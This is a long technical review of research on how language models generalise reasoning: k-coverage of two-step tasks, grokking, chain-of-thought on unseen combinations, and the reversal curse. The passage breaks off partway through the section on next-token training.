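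But even Llama 3.1 8B was sensitive to how a problem was presented. Its average accuracy on rule-priority problems fell from 99.0% to 93.2% when the researchers repeated ten of the premises, and to 89.5% when they moved the simple facts to the start. Rewording lowered accuracy more. Accuracy on three-step rule-priority problems fell from 97.2% to 66.0% when they replaced "Alice is noisy or Alice is cheerful" with the logically equivalent "if Alice is not noisy then Alice is cheerful".

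Changing Alice's name or using new adjectives made almost no difference. This is evidence against memorisation, because new adjectives would also have disrupted recall of memorised problems. The model seems to have learned a method that depends on the wording and layout of its training problems.

Ariyani and colleagues tried to fix the weaknesses by adding varied examples to the training set. Training with repeated premises reduced the harm from repetition, and training with facts in different positions made their order matter less, but accuracy on three-step label-priority problems fell after the second change. As with BERT, training on the variation that caused the errors helped mostly with that variation.

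### Models that write out their reasoning

György and colleagues repeated the test with a small transformer that learned to write out each step of forward chaining before answering. Trained only on rule-priority problems, it got 99.9% of label-priority problems right. These problems were somewhat smaller than Zhang's, with at most 20 adjectives and 40 rules, but a model that answered directly did much worse on them.

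This shows that rule-priority problems can teach a method that transfers. It doesn't fully settle the argument about coverage, because a written proof contains more evidence than an answer alone. A ten-step proof provides ten examples of applying a rule, and individual steps look much the same however the problem was sampled.

Written steps do not help with every kind of new problem. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on similar problems with written proofs, then replaced the names of the statements with symbols that had never appeared in training. The models struggled, especially when a problem contained several new symbols. A transformer represents each symbol as a list of numbers, and training had made the lists for all the unused symbols nearly identical, so the models could hardly distinguish them.

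The model failed on new symbols because they were absent from its training data. To fix this, Lazić and colleagues made it easier for the model to copy symbols from the problem, trained it on a wider range of symbols, and either froze or periodically reset the lists of numbers. Together, these changes allowed it to handle new symbols. The models in the Cardiff experiment by Ariyani's group probably handled new adjectives because those words had already appeared in the ordinary text they were trained on.

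Larger models with general training also do much better when they reason in writing. Vompa and Tammet tested open-weight models with about 30 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. When answering directly, the models scored close to chance on label-priority problems from depth 2 onwards. With written reasoning, Qwen 3 30B stayed above 90% on both samples up to depth 6.

The benefit of step-by-step reasoning depends on the model. In the Cardiff experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek R1's solutions got only 47.6% of three-step label-priority problems right, despite reasoning at length. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99.6% on three-step problems in all three samples when asked to reason step by step. Ariyani and colleagues trace its few mistakes to the meanings of the adjectives. For example, it treated "podgy" and "overweight" as the same property, although they were independent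 in the problems.

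## Two-step inferences whose combination was never seen

Nobody measured how much evidence the SimpleLogic training samples contained for each test problem, so the coverage explanation was hard to test. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines such a measure, which researchers can calculate from a training set before they test any model. The paper applies it to two-step problems where the training examples show only the final answer.

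### Which examples can stand in for each other

Each problem consists of three tokens (the units of text that a model reads), and two functions produce the answer t:

t = f2(f1(x1, x2), x3)

The first function combines x1 and x2 into an intermediate result, and the second combines that result with x3. For example, "Anna" and "mother" identify a woman, and "birthplace" then specifies a fact about her. The model receives the question and the answer but never the woman's name.

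Suppose a training set has four examples, and Anna's mother, Ben's aunt and Carl's teacher are all the same woman.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Anna's mother's birthplace | Leeds |
| Ben's aunt's birthplace | Leeds |
| Anna's mother's job | Dentist |
| Carl's teacher's hobby | Chess |

The examples don't give the job of Ben's aunt, but a learner can infer it. Questions about the birthplace of "Anna's mother" and "Ben's aunt" have the same answer, so the learner can treat the two phrases as interchangeable and answer with Anna's mother's job, "dentist".

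The same method fails for the job of Carl's teacher. The correct answer is again "dentist", but no training question about "Carl's teacher" is also asked about anyone else. The four examples would be the same even if Carl's teacher were a different person. Yet this question would normally count as in-distribution, because the training examples already depend on both of its steps. The fourth example depends on who Carl's teacher is, and the third depends on that woman's job.

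A fifth example, in which Carl's teacher was born in Leeds, would connect her to the others. It would still be weak evidence that they are the same person, since many people come from Leeds. If two descriptions also matched on job and hobby, they would be much more likely to refer to the same person.

Chang and colleagues turn this reasoning into three definitions:

- Two fragments are functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and give the same answer in every context they share.
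- The substitution graph is a network of all possible inputs. A line joins two inputs if swapping equivalent fragments turns one into the other.
- The k-coverage of a training set contains every input that a chain of these lines connects to a training example, along with the training examples themselves.

The job of Ben's aunt is inside 1-coverage but outside 2-coverage, because the two descriptions share only one context. The job of Carl's teacher is outside both. (The definitions allow swaps of any part of the input, but no other swap helps here.)

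### Accuracy and the number of shared contexts

For the main experiment, Chang and colleagues used 50 tokens and defined each function by a table of 2,500 random entries. They kept 30% of each table out of training, which left about 61,000 possible inputs, and trained a model on 10,000 of them. The model had the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but started from random weights.

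With only 5,000 examples, every new combination in the test set was within 1-coverage, so a learner that relied on a single shared context could have answered all of them. The trained model needed more evidence. When Chang and colleagues grouped the test inputs by the highest k at which they were still covered, accuracy rose with k. The model became accurate early in training on inputs with strong evidence, but its accuracy on those with weak evidence still lagged after tens of thousands of passes through the data.

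A control group of test inputs required a table entry that training had never used. Accuracy on these inputs stayed at about 1 in 50, the level of guessing, however long training lasted. The entries were random, so no learner could have worked them out, and the control group can't show what happens with inputs like the job of Carl's teacher, where training has used both steps but nothing connects them. The difference between weakly and strongly covered inputs is better evidence, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of shared contexts from that of frequency, because a fragment that appears more often will usually share more contexts.

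The model's internal states also fit the explanation. Chang and colleagues compared the states for pairs of tokens that lead to the same intermediate result with the states for pairs that lead to different results. Same-result pairs were more similar on average, by 0.28 for inputs covered only at k below 3, 0.43 at k = 3, and 0.50 above that. The difference was zero in the control group. The model had evidently learned to represent equivalent pairs similarly, especially where it had stronger evidence that they were equivalent.

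The new combinations come from the same mix as the training examples, so the model's extra errors on them count as overfitting in the three-part split. These errors occur because the training set provides too little evidence, and adding examples fixes them. In a separate test, accuracy on new combinations rose sharply from failure to success at about 20,000 examples.

A short calculation suggests why. Two pairs of tokens that lead to the same intermediate result share about one context on average with 10,000 examples, and nearly four with 20,000. A shared context has to appear in training with both pairs, and doubling the data doubles the chance of each.

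### How much data a two-step task needs

Chang and colleagues prove how the required amount of data grows with the number of tokens, n. Consider a learner that answers correctly exactly when an input is inside k-coverage. With high probability, it gets every new in-distribution combination right once the number of training examples N exceeds roughly

N ≈ n^c, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the exponent is 2 if one shared context is enough, 2.25 if the learner needs two, and close to 2.5 if it needs many. For k of 2 or more, some two-step tasks provably cannot be learned in this way from substantially less data.

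The exponent follows from a counting argument. There are n³ possible inputs, so each one is in the training set with probability p = N/n³. About n pairs of tokens lead to each intermediate result, and two such pairs share np² contexts on average. When that number is small, the chance that they share at least k contexts is roughly (np²)^k. Each pair has about n possible partners and needs a link to at least one, so

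n × (np²)^k ≥ 1

Solving for p and multiplying by n³ gives the exponent above.

To check this, Chang and colleagues varied the number of tokens from 50 to 200. For each number, they looked for the smallest training set that let a model get 99% of new combinations right soon after fitting its training data. The size of this set grew as a power of the number of tokens, with a measured exponent of 2.13 for a model with 68 million parameters, 2.26 for one with 96 million, and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion. At an exponent of 2.26, doubling the number of tokens requires about 4.8 times as many examples.

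The roughly 20-fold increase in model size therefore did not slow the growth in the data required. The measurements cover only a fourfold range of token numbers and locate each threshold only to within about 25%, so the small differences between models mean little. All three exponents lie between 2 and 2.5, as the theorem predicts, but the measurements are too coarse to show exactly how many shared contexts the models needed. Three-step tasks had higher exponents, from 2.50 to 2.61.

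### Rare combinations inside the training distribution

A combination can be formally in-distribution and still have too little supporting evidence. If a fragment appears a tenth as often as the others, it shares about a tenth as many contexts with each of them. Two fragments that are both this rare share about a hundredth as many. Chang and colleagues suggest that this shortage of shared contexts is why language models do badly on rare facts, but their experiments sampled all combinations equally often, so they did not test this explanation.

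The same could happen with argument forms. Suppose a training set contains many problems in which a model derives "not A" by modus ponens and then uses it in a disjunctive syllogism, but very few in which it derives "not A" by modus tollens. The model may then have too little evidence that it can use "not A" in the same way however it was derived. Adding one-step modus tollens problems might not help much, because they would not show how to use the conclusion in a second step.

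Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small models on some sequences of operations and tested them on new sequences, which are closer to new forms of argument. The operations change strings of letters, for example by sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, or picking the most frequent letter.

Models that learned only from final outputs had almost zero accuracy when Pruthi and colleagues made sure that no test sequence was equivalent to a training sequence. Without this restriction, the models seemed to handle many new sequences, but some different sequences have the same effect. For example, if the most frequent letter in a string is a vowel, it makes no difference whether we remove the consonants before or after picking it. The models had mostly learned what whole sequences do, and could reuse that knowledge when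 a new sequence had the same effect as a training sequence.

Accuracy also fell when an operation appeared in different positions, or next to different operations, in testing than in training, including for models that wrote out intermediate results. A training set for logic problems may therefore need to vary where in an argument each form appears, as well as how often.

### When more data helps little

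In some tasks, one part of the input affects the answer in two ways. Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity, and test it by also passing x2 directly to the second function:

t = f2(f1(x1, x2), x2, x3)

Suppose the question is how much Anna and her mother differ in height. We need to know who Anna is both to identify her mother and to compare their heights. Anna's brother Ben has the same mother, so the first step gives the same result for either sibling. But replacing Anna with Ben throughout the question would change the answer, because the siblings differ in height.

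Two pairs of tokens are now interchangeable only if they share both the intermediate result and x2. In the ordinary task with 50 tokens, about 35 pairs lead to each intermediate result. When x2 also has to match, a pair is interchangeable with fewer than one other pair on average. Additional examples can show existing interchangeable pairs in more contexts, but they can't create new ones.

The models failed to generalise fully even with 50,000 training examples out of about 61,000 possible inputs. Neither a model with 1.5 billion parameters nor Mamba, a different type of network, did any better. After 36,000 passes through the data, a GPT-2-style model got 96% of new combinations right, but its internal states still showed almost no similarity between inputs that shared only the intermediate result. The model had learned a separate representation of that result for each value of x2.

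Training the models to write the intermediate result before the answer reduced the amount of data they needed. The exponent fell from 2.26 to 2.09 for two-step tasks and from 2.58 to 1.76 for three-step tasks. (Experiments on other tasks show mixed results on how far such training carries over.) The training also improved accuracy on tasks with path ambiguity, but accuracy stayed imperfect under conditions that gave perfect results on the ordinary two-step task. Chang and colleagues suggest that path ambiguity may be one reason language models have trouble with planning, where an early choice often affects the outcome in several ways.

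### Generalisation long after the training set is fitted

A model that scores low on new combinations sometimes improves with more training on the same data. Researchers call this late improvement grokking, and first reported it in 2022 for small algorithmic tasks. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found it in two-step questions about facts.

Wang and colleagues generated 40,000 single facts about 2,000 made-up entities, similar to "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". Unlike in Chang and colleagues' main experiment, the training data included all the single facts. It also included many combined facts, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". Wang and colleagues left 5% of the single facts out of every combined fact used in training.

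After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned over 99% of its training examples but had never got more than 9.2% of new combinations right. Many developers would have stopped training there, with an overfitting gap of about 90 points. After around 50 times as much training, the model got almost all new combinations right.

Wang and colleagues explain this by how much the model has to store. It can memorise every combined fact separately, or store the single facts and combine them when needed. In one of their datasets, memorising everything means storing about 314,000 facts. Combining single facts requires storing at most 80,000, because the model needs one copy of them for the first step and another for the second. Memorising is faster to learn, but training includes a penalty on large weights that gradually favours the solution that stores less. A stronger penalty speeds up the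 change, as this explanation predicts.

The ratio of combined facts to individual facts in the training data matters more than the total amount of data. With 18 combined facts for each individual fact, the model got 96.7% of new combinations right before it had finished fitting the training set. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the dataset at a fixed ratio, the model generalised no sooner relative to how fast it learned the training examples.

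He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, using a model that reuses its layers. When they added enough examples of combined facts, the model learned to combine them without the long delay, and its internal steps looked the same as those of a model that had learned slowly. Long training can therefore partly make up for sparse examples.

These results suggest that long training is not overfitting in itself. There was an overfitting gap at 14,000 steps, and stopping there would have preserved it. In the MultiNLI experiment, by contrast, early stopping helped the worst group once it was combined with a different training objective. More training helps if the data favour a general solution that the model has not yet reached.

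### Facts never used in a combination

Wang and colleagues left combinations of certain facts out of the training data. The model learned each of these facts separately, but it could not combine two of them even after 2 million training steps.

The model fails on these combinations because of where it stores facts. It performs the first step in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, and the two sets of layers don't share stored facts. During training, the model stores a fact in the upper layers only if that fact serves as a second step. A fact that appears only on its own stays in the lower layers, where the second step can't use it.

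Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested reserved facts separately in the first and second steps. The model eventually began to generalise when only the first step needed a reserved fact, but it failed throughout training when the second step needed one. The same asymmetry appeared when He and colleagues taught new facts to a model that had already learned to combine old ones.

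The limit does not apply to every kind of two-step question. Wang and colleagues also trained models to compare two entities, for example by age, and these models did generalise to facts that had never appeared in a comparison during training. The model can look up both facts at the same time, in the same layers, so it needs only one copy of each.

Changing the model can also remove the limit. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, passed the input through the same four layers several times, so that both steps could draw on the same stored facts. They used the same numbers of entities and single facts as Wang and colleagues. An ordinary model again failed on the reserved facts, but the looped models learned to combine them, so the training data alone did not determine the failure. The looped models learned this last, after fitting the training set and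 then mastering new combinations of the other facts.

Looping is not always enough, however. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that a looped model was still far from perfect on a related task, especially with facts that were never combined in training. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) gave their models fewer combined examples for each single fact than Kohli and colleagues did. An ordinary looped model answered almost none of their questions about facts that were not combined in training.

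Zhang and Chen also designed looped models that pass the intermediate result to the second step in the same form as an ordinary input. The best of these answered nearly all the questions when trained to predict only the answers. But language models train on every token, and the results were less stable when the looped models were trained this way. One design's accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then declined, ending between 14% and 86% in different runs. It still recalled both facts during the decline, so extra training can destroy a general solution as well as produce one.

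### Two-step questions in larger language models

Pre-trained models have a similar difficulty. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes models that could name a person's friend and give the friend's birthday, but usually could not answer a direct question about the birthday of that person's friend if those people had not appeared in training questions that combined facts.

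Models can fail at two-step inferences even when the facts are in the prompt. The models in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) read three people's birth years and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, then had to give a birth year directly. None reliably beat guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text.

The leading commercial models have become a good deal better at combining real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Filler text after the question gives a model more room to compute, and without it Gemini scored 46%. There is a small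 chance that Gemini was reasoning in a form hidden from the test.

Greenblatt chose questions that models were unlikely to have memorised, so Gemini was probably combining facts. But nobody outside Google knows how often Gemini's training text used those facts as the second step of other inferences. A well-known fact could appear in that role many times, while an invented fact appears there only in examples that the researchers provide. This may explain why models do better with real facts, which would fit the coverage explanation.

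### What random tables leave out

Chang and colleagues used random tables so that models could generalise only by swapping equivalent fragments. Logic and ordinary language contain other regularities, and the researchers describe two other ways to generalise. A model can use a general property of a function, such as the fact that the order of its inputs does not matter. It can also reuse the same operation in different positions, as the looped models do.

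Both routes matter for argument forms such as modus tollens, which works for any statements A and B, and works the same way at the start of an argument as at the end. A model that had learned this could use the form in a combination far outside its k-coverage, which a model limited to swapping fragments could not do. Chang and colleagues similarly argue that no finite set of examples would show such a model that, for statements it has never seen, "not p" is false whenever p is true.

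This makes the theory harder to test on real language models. If a model succeeds outside its coverage, Chang and colleagues attribute the success to one of the other routes, so only tasks that rule out those routes can prove the theory wrong. Their method also requires inputs of a fixed length, and they leave extending it to natural text for future work. For now, k-coverage precisely describes missing evidence in artificial tasks, but we can't use it to measure how much of a language model's trouble with modus tollens comes from the same cause.

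## Written-out reasoning on tasks outside the training data

Most of the models in the two-step experiments had to answer directly. A model that writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) can turn a long problem into a series of short ones, each of which may be familiar even if the whole problem is not. Two groups tested how much this helps on problems outside the training data and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

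### Letter problems with new pairs, letters and lengths

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on strings of letters. Their main experiments use two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. F2 moves the first letter to the end. Each problem gives a string and two operations, and the model writes the result of the first operation before the final answer. For example, F1 followed by F2 turns APPL into NCCY and then into CCYN.

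The models got every problem right when the test used the same pairs of operations as the training set. Under the three-part split, their errors on other problems therefore count as distribution shift. The table gives the results for new pairs.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | First step right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1–F1, F1–F2, F2–F1 | F2–F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1–F2, F2–F1, F2–F2 | F1–F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
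| F1–F2 | F2–F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2–F1 | F1–F2 | 0% | 100% |

A simple shortcut would explain the first two rows. In the first training set, F2 is always followed by F1, so a model can ignore the second label whenever the first is F2 and still get every training problem right. On F2–F2, it would then do the first step correctly but apply F1 in the second. This gives the right answer only for strings such as ANAN, where both operations have the same result. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings have this property, or 0.006%, which rounds to the reported score.

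In the last two rows, the models carried out the operations in the order they had learned. The first step was therefore wrong, but the answer was right because F1 and F2 give the same result in either order. Zhao and colleagues then paired F2 with an operation that reverses the string, where the order does matter, and accuracy on the swapped order was zero.

Accuracy was also zero on operations absent from training. This was inevitable, because a model trained without the label F2 has no information about what it means.

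The test with new letters is more informative. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on strings of the letters A to M and tested it on strings of the letters N to Z. In one problem, the model had to apply F2 and then F1 to the string NNNQ.

| | Correct | Model |
|---|---|---|
| After F2 (first letter to the end) | NNQN | AACE |
| After F1 (13 places along) | AADA | NNPR |

The model went wrong in the first step. Moving a letter to the end does not change which letters are in the string, so in training the result of this step had only contained letters from A to M. The model wrote letters from that range, although none of them were in the question. Its second step was correct for the string it had written, since F1 turns AACE into NNPR. A person who understood F2 could apply it to any symbols, but the model had apparently learned something narrower.

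Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on other lengths, getting no strings of two, three, five or six letters right. Given IGLLQ, one model produced a four-letter answer, TYYV, instead of TYYDV. A rule that always produces four letters fitted the training data perfectly.

Fine-tuning repaired the failure on new operations, even when only about 0.015% of the data came from the new pair. By the logic of inoculation, this suggests that the models lacked examples rather than ability. Zhao and colleagues call such fine-tuning a patch, because it extends the training distribution slightly without giving the model a general method. Their results with new strings support this view, since fine-tuning helped when the added strings were close to the test strings but hardly at all when they differed in three positions.

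### Short chains that extend to longer ones

In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) obtained much better results on a similar task called Atom-Task. It has five operations on strings of Greek letters: reverse the string, swap letters in fixed pairs (α with β, γ with δ, ε with ω), double each letter, remove repeats, and move the first letter to the end. For example, doubling, reversing and then swapping turns αγ into ααγγ, then γγαα, then δδββ.

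They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pre-trained model, to write out each step with the current string and the remaining operations. The training sets in the table contain about 5,000 steps each, and each test has 500 problems.

| Training problems | Steps written out | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three steps | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
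| Three and five steps | Yes | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Three steps | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

The model trained on three-step problems solved most nine-step problems when it wrote out its steps, but very few when it did not. Training on single steps alone helped much less, so the model also needed some examples of how to chain steps.

Liang and colleagues then left one operation out of all the longer training problems, so it appeared only in single-step problems. Accuracy on nine-step problems ranged from 66.7% when they left out doubling to 87.1% when they left out reversing. If the test used the five operations equally often, about 87% of the nine-step problems contained the omitted operation. The model must therefore have combined that operation with others in many cases, although no training problem did so.

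Listing the input and the remaining operations in the written steps helped more on longer problems. Without them, average accuracy fell from 96.9% to 95.6% on three-step problems and from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step problems. The original question presumably still listed the operations, but the model had to keep track of how many it had done.

Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 30,000 mathematics problems from MetaMathQA and tested them on GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems described earlier.

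| Model | Before fine-tuning | Trained on worked solutions | Trained on answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.5% | 39.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.4% | 79.2% | 19.4% |

Qwen probably did worse after training on answers alone because it stopped writing out its reasoning. Liang and colleagues also tested training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer. Accuracy stayed between 36.6% and 38.7% for Llama and between 78.6% and 79.5% for Qwen. But Liang and colleagues describe MetaMathQA and GSM8K as the same family of problems, so the individual steps were probably familiar. The test shows that written solutions help, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar steps.

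### How errors on single steps add up

Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much error can build up over a chain. The error on the whole task is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on the steps:

R(whole task) ≤ C × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T), where C = Bk / log 2

Here T is the number of steps and k is the number of tokens the model writes in each one. R is the average loss, which is higher when the model gives the right token a lower probability, and B is the largest loss allowed for one token. The constant C does not depend on the number of steps.

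The proof uses the first step that goes wrong. Everything before it is right, so the model has the same context as in the correct solution. The model then gives a wrong token the highest probability, so the right token has a probability of at most one half. The loss on that token is at least log 2, and the average over the k tokens in the step is at least (log 2)/k. The loss on the final answer can't exceed B, so it is at most Bk/log 2 times the loss on that step.

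A simpler version of the argument uses the chance of a mistake instead of the loss. If each of nine steps goes wrong 1% of the time, the whole chain goes wrong at most 9% of the time. The bound on the loss is much looser. With 20 tokens per step and a maximum penalty of 6.9 (corresponding to a probability of 0.1%), C is about 200. The theorem explains why a model that is very good at single steps can solve a long problem it has never seen, but it cannot predict scores like those in the tables.

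The sum refers to the steps that the target task requires. If the training steps come from a different distribution, each one adds a term:

R(whole task) ≤ C × [(Q₁ + d₁) + (Q₂ + d₂) + … + (Q_T + d_T)]

Q is the error on the training version of a step. The added term d is the largest difference between the errors on the training version and the target version, for any model of the type in question. It is zero if the two versions have the same distribution. If the target steps use letters that never appeared in training, some models will do perfectly on the training steps and badly on the target steps, so d is large. (A further term covers the error from learning from a limited sample. For n training examples per step, it grows in proportion to √(T/n).)

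When d is large, good performance on the training steps no longer guarantees good performance on the task. The model may still succeed, because the formula gives only an upper limit.

Longer chains can also make each step less familiar, even when the operation itself appeared in training. The model trained on single steps got 91.8% of three-step problems right, which implies about 97.2% accuracy per step if mistakes were independent. At that rate it would get 77% of nine-step problems right, but it got only 22%. It had never seen a list of nine remaining operations, and repeated doubling can make the strings longer than those in training.

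### Why the two experiments disagree

The results differ most on new combinations of familiar operations. The variety of the training data is a better explanation for this than written-out reasoning, which cannot be the main reason because both groups had their models write out intermediate results and the operations still to do. Zhao's models were trained on at most three pairs of operations, and one operation often predicted the next. In Atom-Task, five operations can form 125 three-step sequences, so a model that guesses the next operation instead of reading it will usually be wrong.

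Zhao and colleagues could test this explanation by adding more operations and varying the number of steps, while leaving some pairs out of the training data. If accuracy on those pairs stayed close to zero, a lack of variety would not explain the failure.

The two studies conflict less on unfamiliar steps. Zhao's models failed on new letters and new lengths, and Liang's formula does not guarantee success in such cases. But Liang and colleagues did not test operations or symbols that were absent from training, so the agreement is between one group's experiments and the other's theorem. Together they suggest that a model that writes out its steps can succeed on new combinations well outside k-coverage if training has taught it to read and carry out each step, but that a step it has not learned can spoil the whole chain.

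Zhao and colleagues have a theorem of their own, but it compares whole problems rather than steps:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term for limited data

Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 to 1. When none of the test problems could have appeared in training, Δ is 1, and the right-hand side of the formula is larger than B, the largest error possible. The formula is then true whatever the model does, so it cannot explain why models fail on new combinations. The proof also treats the trained model as if Zhao and colleagues had chosen it before seeing the data, so it does not account for overfitting.

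### Whether results from small models carry over to large ones

Zhao and colleagues argue that their findings apply to language models in general. They trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch and saw the same kinds of failure at every size. They also fine-tuned two pre-trained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B. Both scored perfectly on familiar pairs of operations, but on new combinations of familiar operations Llama scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, neither model could reliably solve problems with one or three steps.

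This is good evidence that pre-training does not prevent a model from learning a narrow rule during fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about how these models reason without such fine-tuning. They were fine-tuned on about 3 million examples of a very uniform task (24,000 updates of 128 examples each), whereas Liang's group used at most 15,000 for Atom-Task. The labels F1 and F2 also have no meaning outside the experiment, so the models couldn't draw on what they already knew about shifting letters or rearranging strings. A fairer test of their general ability would describe the operations in words and skip the fine-tuning.

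Pre-training does seem to help when a model can use it. With about 170 training problems, a tenth of the three-step training set, Liang's model got 91.9% of three-step problems and 58.7% of seven-step ones right. A model starting from random weights would be unlikely to learn five operations from so few examples. The written reasoning of Qwen 3 30B on SimpleLogic also suggests that pre-training helps.

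Results from small models may also be misleading when a test uses new symbols. A model trained from scratch on A to M, as in the experiments by Lazić's group, has learned nothing about N to Z as inputs, whereas a pre-trained model has been trained on every letter in many contexts. For a large model, the equivalent of an unseen letter would be a concept or form of argument missing from its training text, and outsiders can rarely tell which ones are missing.

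Neither group studied the methods behind the strongest current models. Liang and colleagues say their theory does not cover reinforcement learning or systems that search through many possible solutions.

### Proofs of open problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results from an internal model, which it describes in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. The conjecture concerns large sets of simple equations of which 99% can be true at once. It states that finding values that make even 1% of them true is NP-hard, meaning no fast method exists unless a very wide range of difficult problems all have one. A computer has checked the proof in Lean, a language for formal mathematics.

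Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing information with built-in redundancy, so that checking a few places can reveal errors. After studying the proof with other specialists, Moshkovitz related the new construction to a well-known code on which earlier attempts had got stuck, calling it "Hadamard with a noise test" in a talk abstract reproduced by Aaronson (2026) in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*.

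This result counts against the strongest version of Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that written reasoning is pattern matching, fundamentally limited by the training data, rather than genuine logical inference. No one had written a proof of the conjecture for the model to imitate, and specialists did not know the central construction. The same release contains a faster way to multiply matrices that, according to Aaronson, takes a completely different approach from earlier record-setting methods.

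Each small step in these proofs may well be familiar and only the combination new, since any formal proof consists of steps that follow a small set of rules. But if "familiar patterns" includes the basic rules of logic, the claim that models rely on familiar patterns no longer implies that they will fail on new problems. Liang's formula shows how familiar steps can solve an unfamiliar task. Other AI results fit the description of familiar steps in a new combination better than the Unique Games proof does. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says of an earlier result, which used known tools in a new area, that the model did not invent anything fundamentally new.

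The proofs are much weaker evidence that models handle rare patterns reliably, because the published ones are a selection of successes. The model attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), and Aaronson puts the number of results released at 372, or roughly one for every 11 attempts. This ratio isn't an error rate for ordinary reasoning, since many of the other problems may be too hard.

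Failed attempts also matter less in mathematical research than in most uses of a model. If one attempt in a hundred produces a valid proof and a proof checker can identify it, the problem is solved. Someone who asks a model a question that depends on modus tollens usually gets one answer and has no proof checker.

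## Facts learned in one direction and asked in the other

A model that writes out its reasoning still has to recall the facts it reasons from, and it may be able to recall a fact in only one direction. In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Researchers call this the reversal curse. A model trained on "A is B" often fails when a question gives B and asks for A.

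### The original experiments

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. The name always came first for some celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description came first for others. Each group had 30 facts, each worded in 30 ways, and the test used new wordings in both orders.

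| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is partly an effect of the marking, because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. When asked in the opposite order, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random one, so it had not even partly learned the reverse. Using larger models or more paraphrases made no difference. Neither did adding 30 other facts in both orders, which might have taught the model that such facts are reversible.

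Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it named 79% of them. When they gave it each of those parents and asked for a child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though they asked ten times and counted one correct answer as a success. This evidence is harder to interpret, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and it may have learned to withhold information about private individuals. But Llama 1 models without that kind of training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

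### Which reversals are valid

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) defines the problem using a relation R and its inverse R⁻¹. The model handles "a R b" but has trouble with "b R⁻¹ a". For example, if Alice's husband is Bob, then Bob's wife is Alice. Describing the problem as "A is B" is looser because it leaves out the change of relation, and swapping only the names gives "Bob's husband is Alice", which is false.

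Swapping the two sides of a sentence is valid when "is" expresses identity, as in "the first woman in space was Valentina Tereshkova", but not for "dogs are mammals" or for conditionals, where it leads to affirming the consequent. The valid counterpart of "if A then B" is "if not B then not A", which is the basis of modus tollens. Berglund and colleagues suggest testing whether models can also reverse implications, but their example, going from "X implies Y" to "not X implies not Y", is invalid.

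A fix therefore has to make a model answer valid reverse questions without making it reverse every statement. Some valid reverse questions also have several answers, since a parent may have more than one child.

### What next-token training leaves out

When a model trains on "Alice's husband is Bob", the part of the loss that links the two people is

loss = −log p(Bob | "Alice's husband is")

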